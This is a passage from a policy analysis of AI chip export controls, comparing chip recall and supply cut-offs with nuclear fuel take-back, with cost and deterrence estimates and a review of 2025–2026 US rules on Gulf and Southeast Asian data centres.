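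Use in a reactor makes the same fuel lethally radioactive. Ten years after discharge, the radiation at the surface of a typical spent assembly still exceeds 10,000 rem an hour, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, enough to give a person a fatal dose of about 500 rem in three minutes. The fuel also gives off roughly 10 kilowatts of heat per tonne a year after it leaves the reactor and 2 or 3 kilowatts after five years. Operators therefore keep it under water for years, then load it into thick steel casks that can weigh more than 100 tonnes each and hold only about 10 tonnes of fuel.

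If the fuel partner's reactors had run for 20 years, they would have produced about 720 tonnes of spent fuel, enough to fill 72 casks. The fuel in the two cores would fill another 16 or so. Suppose the exporter had ten casks and each round trip took two months. Moving the older fuel alone would take 16 months, and the recently used fuel would still be too hot to ship. Yet an exporter worried about weapons would want the spent fuel back most. About 1 per cent of the 720 tonnes, or some 7 tonnes, is plutonium, and the IAEA assumes that 8 kg is enough for a bomb.

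Recalling the spare reloads, by contrast, would immediately affect the partner's electricity supply. After a cut-off, each reactor could run for only 0 to 18 months, instead of 18 to 36.

### How long it would take to remove 100,000 chips

AI chips are more like the centrifuges Libya gave up than like spent fuel. Libya renounced its secret nuclear programme in December 2003, and by the end of January 2004 an American aircraft had flown out about 25 tonnes of equipment and documents. Washington lifted most of its economic sanctions on Libya later in 2004.

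The chip partner's 100,000 chips weigh much more. In eight-GPU servers of about 130 kg each, they come to about 1,600 tonnes. They would fill about 1,390 of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks, which hold 72 GPUs and weigh 1.36 tonnes each according to Nvidia, for a total of about 1,900 tonnes.

Each rack draws about 120 kilowatts and sheds most of the heat through liquid coolant, which enters through hoses with quick-release couplings. To remove one, technicians would have to shut it down, close off and drain the coolant, disconnect the power and network cables, and crate it. If *R* is the number of racks, *h* the hours a crew needs for each, *c* the number of crews at work and *H* the hours worked per day, the job takes

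*R* × *h* / (*c* × *H*) days.

If each rack takes six hours to remove and 20 crews work 20 hours a day, removing them all would take 21 days. With four people per crew and two shifts a day, the job would require 160 technicians.

| Stage | Assumption | Total for 1,390 racks |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting and crating | 6 hours per rack, 20 crews, 20 hours a day | 21 days |
| Trucks to the airport | 12 crated racks of 1.7 tonnes each | 116 truckloads |
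| Flights | 70 racks per large cargo aircraft | 20 flights |

If each rack took three times as long and only half the crews could work, the job would take about 18 weeks. The shorter estimate seems at least plausible given how quickly racks have been installed. Nvidia said that xAI began training on Colossus 1, which has 100,000 H100s in about 1,500 racks, 19 days after the first rack arrived.

Because chips are easier to handle than spent fuel, a willing partner could return them in weeks, while the last of its spent fuel might not leave for years. But an unwilling partner could also move the chips elsewhere within weeks.

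### Consent, courts and compensation

An unwilling host country can block the removal of chips by refusing visas, electricity or entry to the data centre, all of which a crew of 160 foreign technicians would need for three weeks of work. Sending soldiers to seize them from a country that was recently a trusted customer would be an act of war, and the fighting would probably wreck many of the chips.

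If the host government refused to return chips or fuel, the exporter would struggle to recover them through the courts. An exporter normally can't enforce a promise between governments in an ordinary court. If the partner's state-owned company signed a contract to return the chips, an American court could hear a claim because the contract is commercial activity, but it could generally order the seizure only of property in the United States. The exporter would need a judge in the partner's own country to order the chips' return. Arbitration helps somewhat, since more than 170 states have joined the New York Convention and promised to enforce foreign awards. However, they may refuse to enforce an award that offends their public policy, and many protect government property from seizure.

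Compensation could also make recall a weaker deterrent. If a chip recall copied the Indian agreement and the chips had a market value of $15,000 each, the exporter would have to pay $1.5 billion before removing them. The partner's loss over three years would fall from about $6 billion to $4.5 billion. Recall would then deter a breach worth $2 billion to the partner only if the partner thought the chance of losing the chips was above 44 per cent, up from 33 per cent without compensation. A chip agreement could deny compensation to a partner that had broken its promises, but a partner would resist that term more strongly than one that only covers termination without fault.

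A partner that expected to lose the chips would also gain from the delay caused by each extra round of consultation, because the chips earn about $170 million a month at the rental price used earlier.

### What inspectors could count

The fuel partner has to report each fuel assembly to the IAEA by its identification number, and inspectors monitor the storage pools with cameras and seals. Spent fuel is hard to hide because of its radiation, its heat and the equipment needed to lift it.

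No international body keeps such accounts for chips. An exporter could build a list from manufacturers' serial numbers, and the cryptographic checks on newer chips would expose a fake. Inspectors would not need to check every rack. If the partner had replaced 10 per cent of the racks with dummies, a random check of 22 would find at least one with a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.1)^22 ≈ 90 per cent.

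But that would only prove that racks were missing. The partner could have moved 10,000 chips, about 139 racks, in 12 truckloads on a single night. All 1,390 racks together draw some 170 megawatts, which is hard to disguise, but a dozen racks draw about 1.5 megawatts, as much as an ordinary commercial building might. An H100 removed from its server is smaller still. Inspectors could find a large cluster but would have little chance of finding one that had been split up and scattered.

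A partner that surrendered every chip would still have the buildings, cooling systems and grid connection. Before the 2026 war, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre in the United Arab Emirates took around 22 months on average, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). The partner could refill the halls with racks that a front company had bought elsewhere, much as Russian buyers obtained servers through India. Supplying undeclared fuel would be harder, because an assembly has to suit the reactor and satisfy its regulator, and IAEA inspectors would notice it.

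### Data centres under fire in the Gulf

An exporter can lose access to hardware even in a friendly country, as the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel shows. Data centres in Bahrain and the Emirates were among the first targets of Iranian drones and missiles. Just Security reports that Amazon's servers in both countries went offline in early March and were still offline in July, when Iranian missiles hit its data centres in Bahrain again. Strikes had also disrupted Gulf ports and delayed shipments.

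Although Amazon owned this equipment and the host governments were American partners with every reason to help, the company could not restore service for more than four months. The outage does not show how long a removal would take, since Amazon may have judged that the servers were not worth the risk to its staff. But a removal would have required crews, cargo airlines and insurers to accept the same risk. An exporter might want to recall chips because a war or coup had made their future uncertain, but those same conditions would make a recall hardest to carry out.

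While the fighting continued, the July 2026 rule that opened licence-free trade with the Emirates also ended the security conditions on earlier shipments. Any return condition in the licences for those shipments would have ended too. Just Security warned that the US government now had less visibility and legal authority in the Emirates.

### Leasing and retained title

If the seller cannot take chips back, it could instead keep ownership of them. Under a lease, the partner pays to use the chips and must return them when the lease ends or if the partner breaks its terms. In a sale with retained title, the buyer similarly takes possession, but the seller keeps ownership until the buyer meets certain conditions.

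In the 1950s the United States leased enriched uranium to foreign research reactors and expected them to return the spent fuel. A finding in U.S. law also held that the government must own all special nuclear material in the country. Congress removed that finding in 1964, according to the notes to the U.S. Code (2010). Private companies could then own their fuel, while the government controlled it through licences.

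The Soviet Union took back spent fuel from power reactors it had supplied, including Finland's Loviisa plant, which sent its fuel to Russia until 1996. Customers liked the arrangement because it solved their waste problem. The 1988 agreement to supply India's Kudankulam plant also required Moscow to take back all the spent fuel, but a supplementary agreement in 1998 dropped that requirement and let India reprocess the fuel, according to India Environment Portal's *Spent nuclear fuel*.

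Leasing faced a much harsher test in aviation when Western sanctions in 2022 obliged lessors to end their contracts with Russian airlines. More than 400 foreign-owned aircraft were in Russia at the time. Russia had joined the Cape Town Convention, a treaty that helps owners repossess aircraft, but in March 2022 it passed a law that let airlines register the aircraft in Russia and keep flying them. AerCap, the largest lessor, recovered 22 of the 135 aircraft it had leased to Russian airlines and wrote off the other 113.

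Aircraft should be easier to recover than chips. They are large, carry registration marks, need regular servicing, and can be seized when they land abroad, which is how lessors recovered some of them. A leased chip never has to leave the data centre. Leasing would therefore strengthen the exporter's legal claim but barely improve its chance of getting the chips back from a hostile government.

### American-run data centres

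Washington is in a much stronger position when an American company owns and runs the data centre. Under the 2025 deal with the Emirates, the state-backed AI company G42 would reportedly receive a fifth of up to 500,000 chips a year. The rest would go to American companies operating data centres there, according to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*. The US government could order such a company to stop serving a customer, and the company could comply from its own offices without moving any hardware.

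| Arrangement | Who holds the chips | What the exporter's side can do without the host's help |
|---|---|---|
| Outright sale | The partner | Stop further deliveries and service |
| Lease or retained title | The partner | Also claim ownership in court and against insurers |
| Data centre owned and run by an American company | The company, on the partner's territory | Also refuse customers and shut the machines down |
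| Partner rents chips located in the United States | A company under US law | End all access |

The breach in the running case, renting computing power to an excluded company, would then need the American operator's help or negligence. The government can punish the operator because it has staff and property in the United States. If a shutdown order worked as reliably as the on-chip licence in the earlier example, the partner's risk of losing the use of the chips would again be 18 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a recall of chips it held itself. The partner might also lose less, because it would not have paid for the chips.

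The host country can still take over the data center. Just Security noted that Gulf states might "even try to seize control of the chips" if AI became important enough to them. A seizure would be far more visible than a forbidden rental contract, so the exporter would not have to discover the breach or argue about whether it had happened. But with enough skilled staff, the host would find the seized chips nearly as useful as chips it had bought.

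How much of this protection remains depends on the details of ownership. If G42 owned a whole campus and American companies rented space and chips in it, an order to those companies would empty only their part of the campus. "Data embassies" would put data in a foreign data centre under American jurisdiction, but would not change who physically controls the building. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become an American company with mostly American investors. That would give Washington more oversight of the firm, but the chips would stay in Abu Dhabi.

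Partners that want control over their own AI systems will also value these arrangements less than outright purchase. The Emirates accepted the 2025 split when American rules still restricted every chip it wanted. Since the July 2026 rule, it has had much less reason to accept a similar split.

### Why a recall right can be worth keeping

An exporter's claim to goods it cannot take back by force may still be worth money. AerCap received $645 million in a 2023 settlement over 17 of its lost aircraft, and in 2025 a London court ordered insurers to pay it about $1 billion. AerCap would have had no claim to either payment if it had sold the aircraft outright. An exporter that kept title to 100,000 chips could likewise pursue the partner's assets abroad, or sue a foreign buyer that acquired some of the chips.

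Recall can also make it easier for the exporter to take other action, because a refusal to return chips by a fixed date is easy to prove, while governments can argue for years over whether a rental contract broke a promise. Suppose a cut-off would cost the partner $10 billion, and a breach has a 50 per cent chance of being discovered and, if discovered, a 40 per cent chance of leading to a cut-off. The overall risk of a cut-off is 20 per cent and the expected loss is $2 billion, no more than the gain from the breach. If a refused recall raised the chance of action to 70 per cent, the overall risk would rise to 35 per cent and the expected loss to $3.5 billion, enough to deter the breach.

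The recall clause could backfire if the exporter demanded the chips back, was refused and did nothing, because other partners would learn that its written rights meant little. An honest buyer might also fear a recall for unrelated political reasons and pay less for the chips, as it would if the exporter could switch them off remotely. Both problems are smaller if the agreement lists a few serious breaches that justify a recall, such as barring inspectors, and specifies the sanctions for refusing to return the chips.

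A recall right is most useful when the partner wants to settle. Iran shipped its uranium because the deal fixed the quantity, the order of events and the reward. Taiwan and the United States had to work out the costs and timetable along the way, which took years. A chip agreement could fix much of this in advance by listing serial numbers, setting a deadline and stating who pays to fly the chips back.

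The exporter could also let the partner destroy the chips on site while inspectors check them against the list. It would lose the chips' resale value but would need no cargo aircraft, and the partner would not have to watch a former supplier remove equipment the partner had bought. Spent fuel cannot be dealt with this way, because its plutonium remains dangerous for thousands of years wherever it is.

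## How the threat to end future chip supply is used, and what it costs the partner

An exporter that cannot get its chips back can still refuse to send more. How much this threat deters a partner depends on what the future deliveries are worth, how many remain, and what the partner would gain by breaking its promise.

### Promises that no court will enforce

*A Theory of Self-enforcing Agreements* (Telser, 1980) studies agreements in which no court or referee settles disputes. The only remedy for a broken promise is to stop dealing with whoever broke it, so each side keeps its word as long as it expects to gain more from continued trade than from cheating now. Governments that make promises about AI chips are in much the same position.

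The threat to end future supply fails if both sides know which delivery is the last, because once it arrives the partner has no future trade to lose. An exporter that foresees this may decide not to make the last delivery, but then the one before it becomes the last and has the same problem. The same reasoning applies to every earlier delivery, so the two sides never make an agreement. In practice an exporter might sell the last batch anyway because the sale is profitable, and the threat would then work until that batch arrived. Telser concluded that a self-enforcing agreement needs some uncertainty about when it will end.

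Chip supply can meet this condition, because a buyer that wants to stay near the frontier always needs the next generation, but a contract for a fixed number of chips by a fixed date does not.

Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked how valuable future trade must be to deter a firm from cheating. They considered firms that could secretly lower the quality of what they sold, and whose customers could respond only by buying elsewhere. A firm that earned no more than its costs would lose nothing when customers left, so the price had to include a premium large enough that losing it on future sales would outweigh the one-off gain from cheating.

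In chip exports, the partner is the one that might cheat, and its premium is what the chips are worth to it minus what it pays for them. If it pays their full worth, it loses nothing if supply is cut off. An exporter that charges as much as the partner will pay therefore gives up some of its leverage over the partner.

### The cost of three lost years

Suppose the exporter responds to a breach by denying the next *n* yearly tranches. The partner's loss is

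*L* = *V*₁*u*₁/(1 + *r*) + *V*₂*u*₂/(1 + *r*)² + … + *V*ₙ*u*ₙ/(1 + *r*)ⁿ,

where *V* is the value of each tranche to the partner on the day it would have arrived, *u* is the share of the tranche that no other supplier can replace, and *r* is a yearly discount rate, which makes distant losses count for less. The first denied tranche is due a year after the breach.

The chip partner receives 50,000 chips in each yearly tranche. At the $2.35 hourly rent used earlier, each tranche would bring in about $1.03 billion a year if customers rented every chip around the clock, or $0.96 billion after power and cooling, which cost roughly $1,300 per chip a year. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, three years of income after those costs is worth $2.4 billion when the chips are delivered.

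The partner would also have had to buy the chips. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, including its share of the server and network, the tranche costs $1.5 billion, leaving the partner a net gain of $0.9 billion. This is the right *V* for a company, which can put the unspent $1.5 billion to other uses. A government that wants the computing power itself, and can buy nothing comparable with the money, loses closer to $2.4 billion.

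| Tranches still to come | Company, no replacement | Company, half replaced elsewhere | Government, no replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $2.2 billion | $1.1 billion | $6.0 billion |
| 2 | $1.6 billion | $0.8 billion | $4.2 billion |
| 1 | $0.8 billion | $0.4 billion | $2.2 billion |
| 0 | None | None | None |

The first deterrence example assumed that a cut-off would cost the partner $10 billion. A government would lose that much only if it had at least six yearly tranches still to come, and a company would never lose that much, however many tranches remained.

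If the rent falls by 28 per cent, to the lower figure of $1.70 an hour used earlier, the company's loss from three lost tranches falls by almost 80 per cent, from $2.2 billion to less than $0.5 billion. Each tranche then leaves the company only $0.19 billion ahead. At the original rent but a higher purchase price of $40,000 per chip, the loss from three tranches is $1.0 billion. Washington therefore has the most leverage over commercial buyers when chips are scarce and rents are high, and a glut would weaken that leverage even if no rival supplier appeared.

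Telser's point about uncertain endings also shows up in the numbers. If deliveries have no fixed end, but there is a one-in-five chance each year that trade stops for unrelated reasons, the company's expected loss from a cut-off is

*V* × 0.8 / (1 + 0.1 − 0.8) ≈ $2.4 billion.

That loss is slightly larger than the loss under a guaranteed three-year deal, and it stays the same every year. The loss under the three-year deal shrinks to $0.8 billion by the time one tranche remains.

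### What the partner gains by renting to an excluded customer

In the running case, the partner gains only the premium that the excluded company pays over a lawful customer's rent, because the partner could have rented the same chips to a lawful customer instead.

Under a reported deal, Oracle, the American cloud company, would lease China's Tencent about 100,000 chips for five years for about $7 billion. That is $14,000 per chip per year, or $1.60 an hour, which is below both of the one-year H100 rents used above. The comparison is rough because customers usually pay less per hour when they commit for five years, and the chips may not be H100s. But it gives no sign that Chinese customers pay a large premium.

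If an excluded customer paid 20 per cent more than a lawful customer's $14,000 per chip per year, the partner would gain $280 million a year on 100,000 chips, or $0.7 billion over three years when discounted at 10 per cent. The premium would have to be about 57 per cent to produce the $2 billion gain assumed so far. The partner could gain more if it had no lawful customer for the chips. Renting out 100,000 idle chips at $14,000 each per year would be worth $3.2 billion over three years after power and cooling costs, so a country with more data centres than it can fill has a stronger reason to cheat.

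Chinese companies may also have a lawful alternative that limits the premium. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the new American controls on remote access do not, by their terms, cover chips inside the United States, because nobody has exported them. A company that can rent those chips openly has little reason to pay 57 per cent more in another country, unless it wants to hide its activity or fears that the US government will cut it off.

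### How many deliveries must remain

The threat deters when the chance of a cut-off (*p*) times the loss (*L*) exceeds the gain. The table gives the minimum number of yearly tranches that must still be undelivered for the threat to deter a company.

| Gain from the breach, and share replaced elsewhere | Cut-off certain | 50% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.7 billion, none replaced | 1 | 2 | 6 |
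| $0.7 billion, half replaced | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| $2 billion, none replaced | 3 | 7 | Never enough |
| $2 billion, half replaced | 7 | 24 | Never enough |

With three tranches to come, the company keeps its promise in only four of these twelve cases. Once only the third tranche remains, it does so only if the gain from breaking the promise is small, nobody else can supply the chips and a cut-off is certain. At the 20 per cent chance of a cut-off worked out earlier, a three-year deal never deters a company from breaking its promise, even for the smaller gain.

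A 10 per cent discount rate makes deliveries beyond the first ten years or so almost irrelevant, so some cells have no solution. These results assume that every tranche is worth the same. If newer chips made each tranche worth 20 per cent more than the last, nine tranches would be enough in the third row at a 20 per cent chance. Few buyers would plan on growth that fast for nine years.

A government is easier to deter. It would lose $6.0 billion if three tranches were cut off, so its expected loss exceeds a $2 billion gain if the chance of a cut-off is above about one in three.

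However, the government and the company that runs the data centre are often separate, and the company that collects the premium bears only part of the loss from a national cut-off. An operator that holds 5 per cent of a country's chips, and would have bought 5 per cent of its imports, keeps all of its own premium but bears one-twentieth of the national loss. A sanction on the country alone therefore gives the government a reason to police its operators but gives each operator little reason to comply, so the exporter needs penalties for both.

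### Ninety days to get a licence

The United States used the threat in November 2026. Until then, a Chinese company that could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips could apparently rent them in another country. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity as a service was not subject to the EAR.

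*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security interim rule that took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to knowingly supply advanced chips to a data centre that provides "significant volumes" of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the bureau's measure of a chip's computing power, added up over all the chips involved. This is equivalent to 758 H100s or five of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks, according to National Law Review. The chip partner would reach the threshold by renting less than 1 per cent of its 100,000 chips to such companies. The Oracle–Tencent lease, if it involves H100s outside the United States, is about 130 times the threshold.

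Data centres that already served such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) also reports that the only stated penalty for continuing without one is the loss of future supply. BIS does not order these operators to switch off their machines or send them back. WilmerHale could not find a specific prohibition behind the 90-day requirement, so it is unclear what law an operator would break by ignoring it. Legal 500 adds that BIS has not explained what happens to an operator that applies in time and is refused. BIS has also not defined "significant" for existing arrangements, although the 12 million threshold probably applies.

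BIS treats new arrangements more severely. If a data centre switches its chips from a permitted use to a restricted one, BIS regards the switch as a transfer within the country that needs authorisation, even though the chips never leave their racks. Whoever holds the chips must get that authorisation, including an operator that had no part in importing them. For the chip partner, this closes much of the gap left by a promise made only between governments. A rental above the threshold would probably now violate the EAR even if the partner had received the chips without needing a licence, and suppliers that knew of the violation would have to stop servicing the chips.

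The legal basis for that stronger sanction is uncertain. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it explicit power over remote access, and that Congress has not passed it. An operator could argue in court that BIS lacks the authority to regulate what a foreign company does with its own machines, but it would have a much harder time arguing that BIS must license its next shipment. This doubt about BIS's authority makes the threat to future supply relatively more important.

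Exporters now do part of the work of detecting breaches, which BIS previously had to do itself. They must collect evidence of how a data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide it, the exporter is presumed to know of a forbidden use and cannot ship unless it resolves the doubt, so an operator that does not answer can lose its next delivery. BIS can also tell individual companies by letter that specified customers or destinations need a licence, which lets it target a cut-off without changing the rule for a whole country.

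BIS has threatened governments as well as operators. It says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and will consider import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips, a lower status in the American export control system, and measures against the people and companies involved. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) lists the same measures. Import restrictions would affect trade unrelated to AI, so a government could lose well over the value of the chips. None of the measures would recover chips already delivered.

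One part of the rule may make the threat less effective. Since 2023, a control has covered chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China. According to Holland & Knight, BIS now maintains that this always included chips in a foreign data centre where such a company used more than half of the computing power, and advises companies that broke the control to report themselves. Operators that relied on BIS's earlier advice could find that they had been in breach for years. That raises *q*, the risk of a cut-off for partners that try to comply.

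BIS had been more cautious about installed chips earlier in 2026. Guidance it issued then did not require genuine data centre operators to stop using or servicing their chips, until further notice (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items*, 2026).

### Nvidia stops shipping to four countries

The November rule requires a licence for Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. BIS considers applications case by case.

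Ten days after BIS released the rule, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The story, reprinted in CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, is based on accounts from three people with knowledge of the matter. They said Dell and Supermicro, which build Nvidia's chips into servers, had told buyers that Nvidia would not allow their orders to ship. Nvidia declined to comment, and Dell and Supermicro did not respond. One source called the halt a stopgap until the government explains how to apply for licences, and American-owned operators appear to be exempt, according to Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026).

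The reported effects spread to lenders within days. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company, had planned to lease advanced computing power to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Two of the sources said that some bankers who had agreed to finance the project stopped issuing about $500 million in credit, and that ByteDance might drop the deal. At the assumed $30,000 per chip, that credit would have paid for about 17,000 chips. Neither company responded to the newspaper. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) separately warns anyone who finances foreign data centres that the rule may affect existing customer relationships.

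| What happened | Basis |
|---|---|
| Licence requirement for five countries | Published rule |
| 90-day deadline for existing operators | Published rule, as several law firms describe it |
| Nvidia's halt in four countries | Unnamed sources; Nvidia declined to comment |
| Exemption for American-owned operators from the halt | One unnamed source, though consistent with the published rule |
| $500 million of credit stopped | Two unnamed sources |
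| ByteDance's possible withdrawal | Two unnamed sources; no decision reported |

If the reports are right, the halt shows that a supply cut-off can hurt quickly, and in ways the loss formula leaves out. A data centre developer borrows against future rents, so it can lose its financing long before its existing chips become obsolete. The halt also came faster than any formal sanction could have, because Nvidia did not need to wait for BIS to refuse a licence.

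The episode is much weaker evidence that the threat deters, because Nvidia stopped shipments to a whole group of buyers, including any that had never rented a chip to a Chinese company. An executive at a cloud provider told the Financial Times that "no one knows how to apply for this licence". Until operators can get a licence by complying, the episode raises *q* along with *p*.

Buyers also had plenty of warning. In mid-2025 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commerce Department had drafted a rule restricting chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand (Bangkok Post, *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns*). The final rule came more than a year later. Any operator that took the report seriously could have bought extra chips in the meantime, and the rule could not block chips already delivered. Nvidia booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore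 subsidiary in 2025, 72 per cent more than the year before, but that figure includes some sales to Taiwan and China, so it does not show how much Southeast Asian buyers stocked up.

### G42's approvals and their expiry date

The United States has used a more selective form of the threat with Abu Dhabi's G42. The 2025 deal reportedly promised the company about 100,000 chips a year, but each shipment still needed American approval. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the first licences for Nvidia chips under the deal had gone to American-operated projects and none to G42. In November the Commerce Department announced that it had authorised exports to G42 of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or the equivalent, about a third of the company's reported yearly share. G42 had to meet security and reporting requirements in return. The department gave the Saudi company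 Humain the same allowance.

In July 2026 BIS began approving recipients by name instead of approving chips by quantity. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists G42 and its subsidiary Core42 among the recipients that can get advanced chips without a licence, and it sets no maximum number of chips. National Law Review criticises press reports for saying that the rule simply made such goods licence-free, when in fact BIS must approve each recipient by name and the underlying controls remain.

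Under the rule, the approval for G42 and Core42 ends automatically on 6 April 2027, 270 days after it began, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS explains that if the two companies have not become American companies by then, they will have to apply to keep their status. An application goes to the Secretary of Commerce, who must decide within 30 days after consulting the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser. However, the note that sets the expiry date does not mention becoming American. On a literal reading, G42 would lose its approval even if it had reorganised in time, unless BIS published an extension.

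Emirati government agencies and eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) face no expiry date. State-owned corporations do not count as government agencies. The expiry date therefore puts pressure on the two Emirati companies to change their ownership, but not how they use the chips. The new limits on serving Chinese customers apply to them separately, because approval under the July rule does not override controls on end use.

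G42 would probably lose less from the expiry than the loss formula estimates. It would then face the same rules as most other buyers in the Emirates, who need licences but whose applications BIS reviews with a presumption of approval, according to A&O Shearman and Legal 500. It might wait longer for its chips but would probably still get them. Its loss would reach the formula's estimate only if BIS also refused its applications.

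G42 can also buy chips before it needs them. The licence requirement applies to exports and transfers, so chips that arrive before 6 April and stay where they are would not need a licence afterwards. The approval has a known end date and no limit on quantity, so G42 has a reason to order early if Nvidia can deliver in time.

### Whether continued supply gives Washington a hold

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that the United States should keep selling chips even to Chinese companies, because this increases their dependence on American technology. He has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but part of the argument is sound. An exporter cannot threaten to end sales it does not make, and in the loss formula *L* is zero for a country that has never received American chips and does not expect any.

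Huang's argument leaves out the chips already sold. Every tranche adds to the partner's installed base, so a partner that breaks its promise after four tranches has far more computing power than one that breaks it after the first. The exporter gains leverage only if the partner's fear of losing the next tranche grows faster than its ability to manage without it.

In testimony to Congress in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick proposed that allies could buy chips "provided they're run by an approved American data centre operator" and an approved American company ran the cloud service. This arrangement relies much less on the threat to end future chip supply than on American control of the machines, which could stop a forbidden customer immediately.

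Just Security warns that Washington has lost visibility in the Emirates. That is a reason to doubt its leverage there, because an exporter that cannot see how a partner uses its chips will seldom know when to stop the next delivery. National Law Review's history of the controls gives another reason for doubt. When the United States tightened exports to China, the controls curbed direct sales, but demand rose in neighbouring countries, where operators built data centres and rented computing power on the same chips to Chinese customers.

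These positions overlap. Lutnick's arrangement still needs future supply, because the host might seize the machines if it expected no more of them, and Huang's needs some way to detect a breach. Continued supply gives the partner a reason to listen to the exporter, but how much the exporter can demand depends on what it can observe and whether it will act.

### Tranches, expiry dates and standing permissions

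An exporter can authorise the same yearly supply by approving each batch separately, by giving general permission until a fixed date, or by giving permission with no end date and keeping the power to withdraw it.

| | Separate tranches | Permission with an expiry date | Standing permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | G42, November 2025 | G42 from July 2026 | Eight American companies in the Emirates |
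| If the exporter does nothing | Supply stops after the current tranche | Supply stops on the date | Supply continues |
| Most the partner can buy before a breach | One tranche | Whatever arrives before the date | As much as it can afford |
| Burden on a partner that keeps its promises | Delay and doubt at every approval | Doubt as the date approaches | Little |

A standing permission suits a partner that the exporter can punish in other ways, as Washington can punish Amazon. A foreign buyer could use one to stockpile chips, which would weaken the exporter's threat to end supply. The chip partner could order 150,000 chips at once, three years' supply, if it could finance $4.5 billion and Nvidia could deliver them. It could then break its promise and lose nothing for three years except the chance to buy newer designs. Approving the chips in separate tranches of 50,000 would prevent this.

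Tranches, like an expiring on-chip licence, also make it easier for the exporter to cut off supply, because it can do so by leaving an application unanswered. If this raised the chance of a cut-off as much as a refused recall did in the earlier example, from 20 to 35 per cent, the company's expected loss with three tranches still to come would rise from $0.45 billion to $0.78 billion. That is just above the $0.7 billion gain from a 20 per cent premium.

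The margin is so thin that ordinary bureaucracy could remove it. If repeated approvals gave an honest partner even a 5 per cent chance of losing its supply, the penalty for cheating would fall to $0.67 billion and the company would be slightly better off cheating. Delays have a similar effect, because a partner that waits a year for each approval already bears much of the cost of a cut-off. The exporter can limit this risk by publishing the conditions for each approval, setting a deadline for its decision, and stating that a partner that meets them will get its chips.

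Smaller tranches shorten the wait between a breach and its punishment. Under yearly deliveries, a partner that cheats just after a shipment arrives has 12 months before it loses anything. Quarterly deliveries of 12,500 chips would cut this to three months at most, but would require four approvals a year. They would not solve the problem of the last delivery, after which the exporter has nothing left to withhold. To address this, the exporter could commit each year to consider one more year's supply, so that a partner that keeps its promises always has three tranches still to come.

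## Why a supply cut-off can fail: other suppliers, and exporters unwilling to act

Even an exporter that always has three years of deliveries left to withhold can fail to deter a breach. The partner may be able to buy elsewhere, which reduces its loss from a cut-off (*L*), or it may expect the exporter to back down, which lowers the chance it assigns to a cut-off (*p*).

### How India kept Tarapur supplied

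India's Tarapur plant has two small American-built reactors. Under a 1963 agreement, the United States was to supply all their enriched uranium until 1993. In 1978 Congress barred nuclear exports to non-nuclear-weapon states that did not accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, and India would not accept them.

India argued that an American cut-off would release it from the agreement, including the limits on what it could do with the spent fuel. In 1982 the two governments settled the dispute by having France take over the deliveries, while the safeguards at Tarapur stayed in place. France later adopted the same export condition and stopped supplying the plant when the agreement expired in 1993. China then sold India fuel for the reactors, and Russia began doing so in 2001.

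The cut-off never made India meet the American condition. American officials contributed to this failure because they preferred a safeguarded plant running on French fuel to a plant outside safeguards. An importer has little reason to keep its other promises once the exporter has withheld everything it can.

French nuclear fuel worked as well as American fuel, but a country that lost access to American AI chips would have to turn to China, whose chips are slower and scarcer.

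### How many chips China could spare

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Those 1.5 million chips have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia will ship. Even at the upper end of the estimate's range, Huawei's output is only 6 per cent of Nvidia's. Other Chinese companies also make AI chips, so the national total is somewhat higher.

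The best Ascend chip, the 950DT, does arithmetic about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. But it moves data in and out of memory about as fast as the H100, and memory speed matters more than arithmetic speed for much of the work of running models.

The main limit on Huawei's output is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign memory in 2026. With only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

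Huawei exports few of its AI chips. Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, said in September 2026 that the company could not meet even Chinese demand and had no plan for a full expansion abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. He added that it supplies limited volumes to some countries where demand is especially strong, but did not name the countries or give the volumes. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* cites a Bloomberg report that Huawei is also exploring sales to Malaysia and Egypt.

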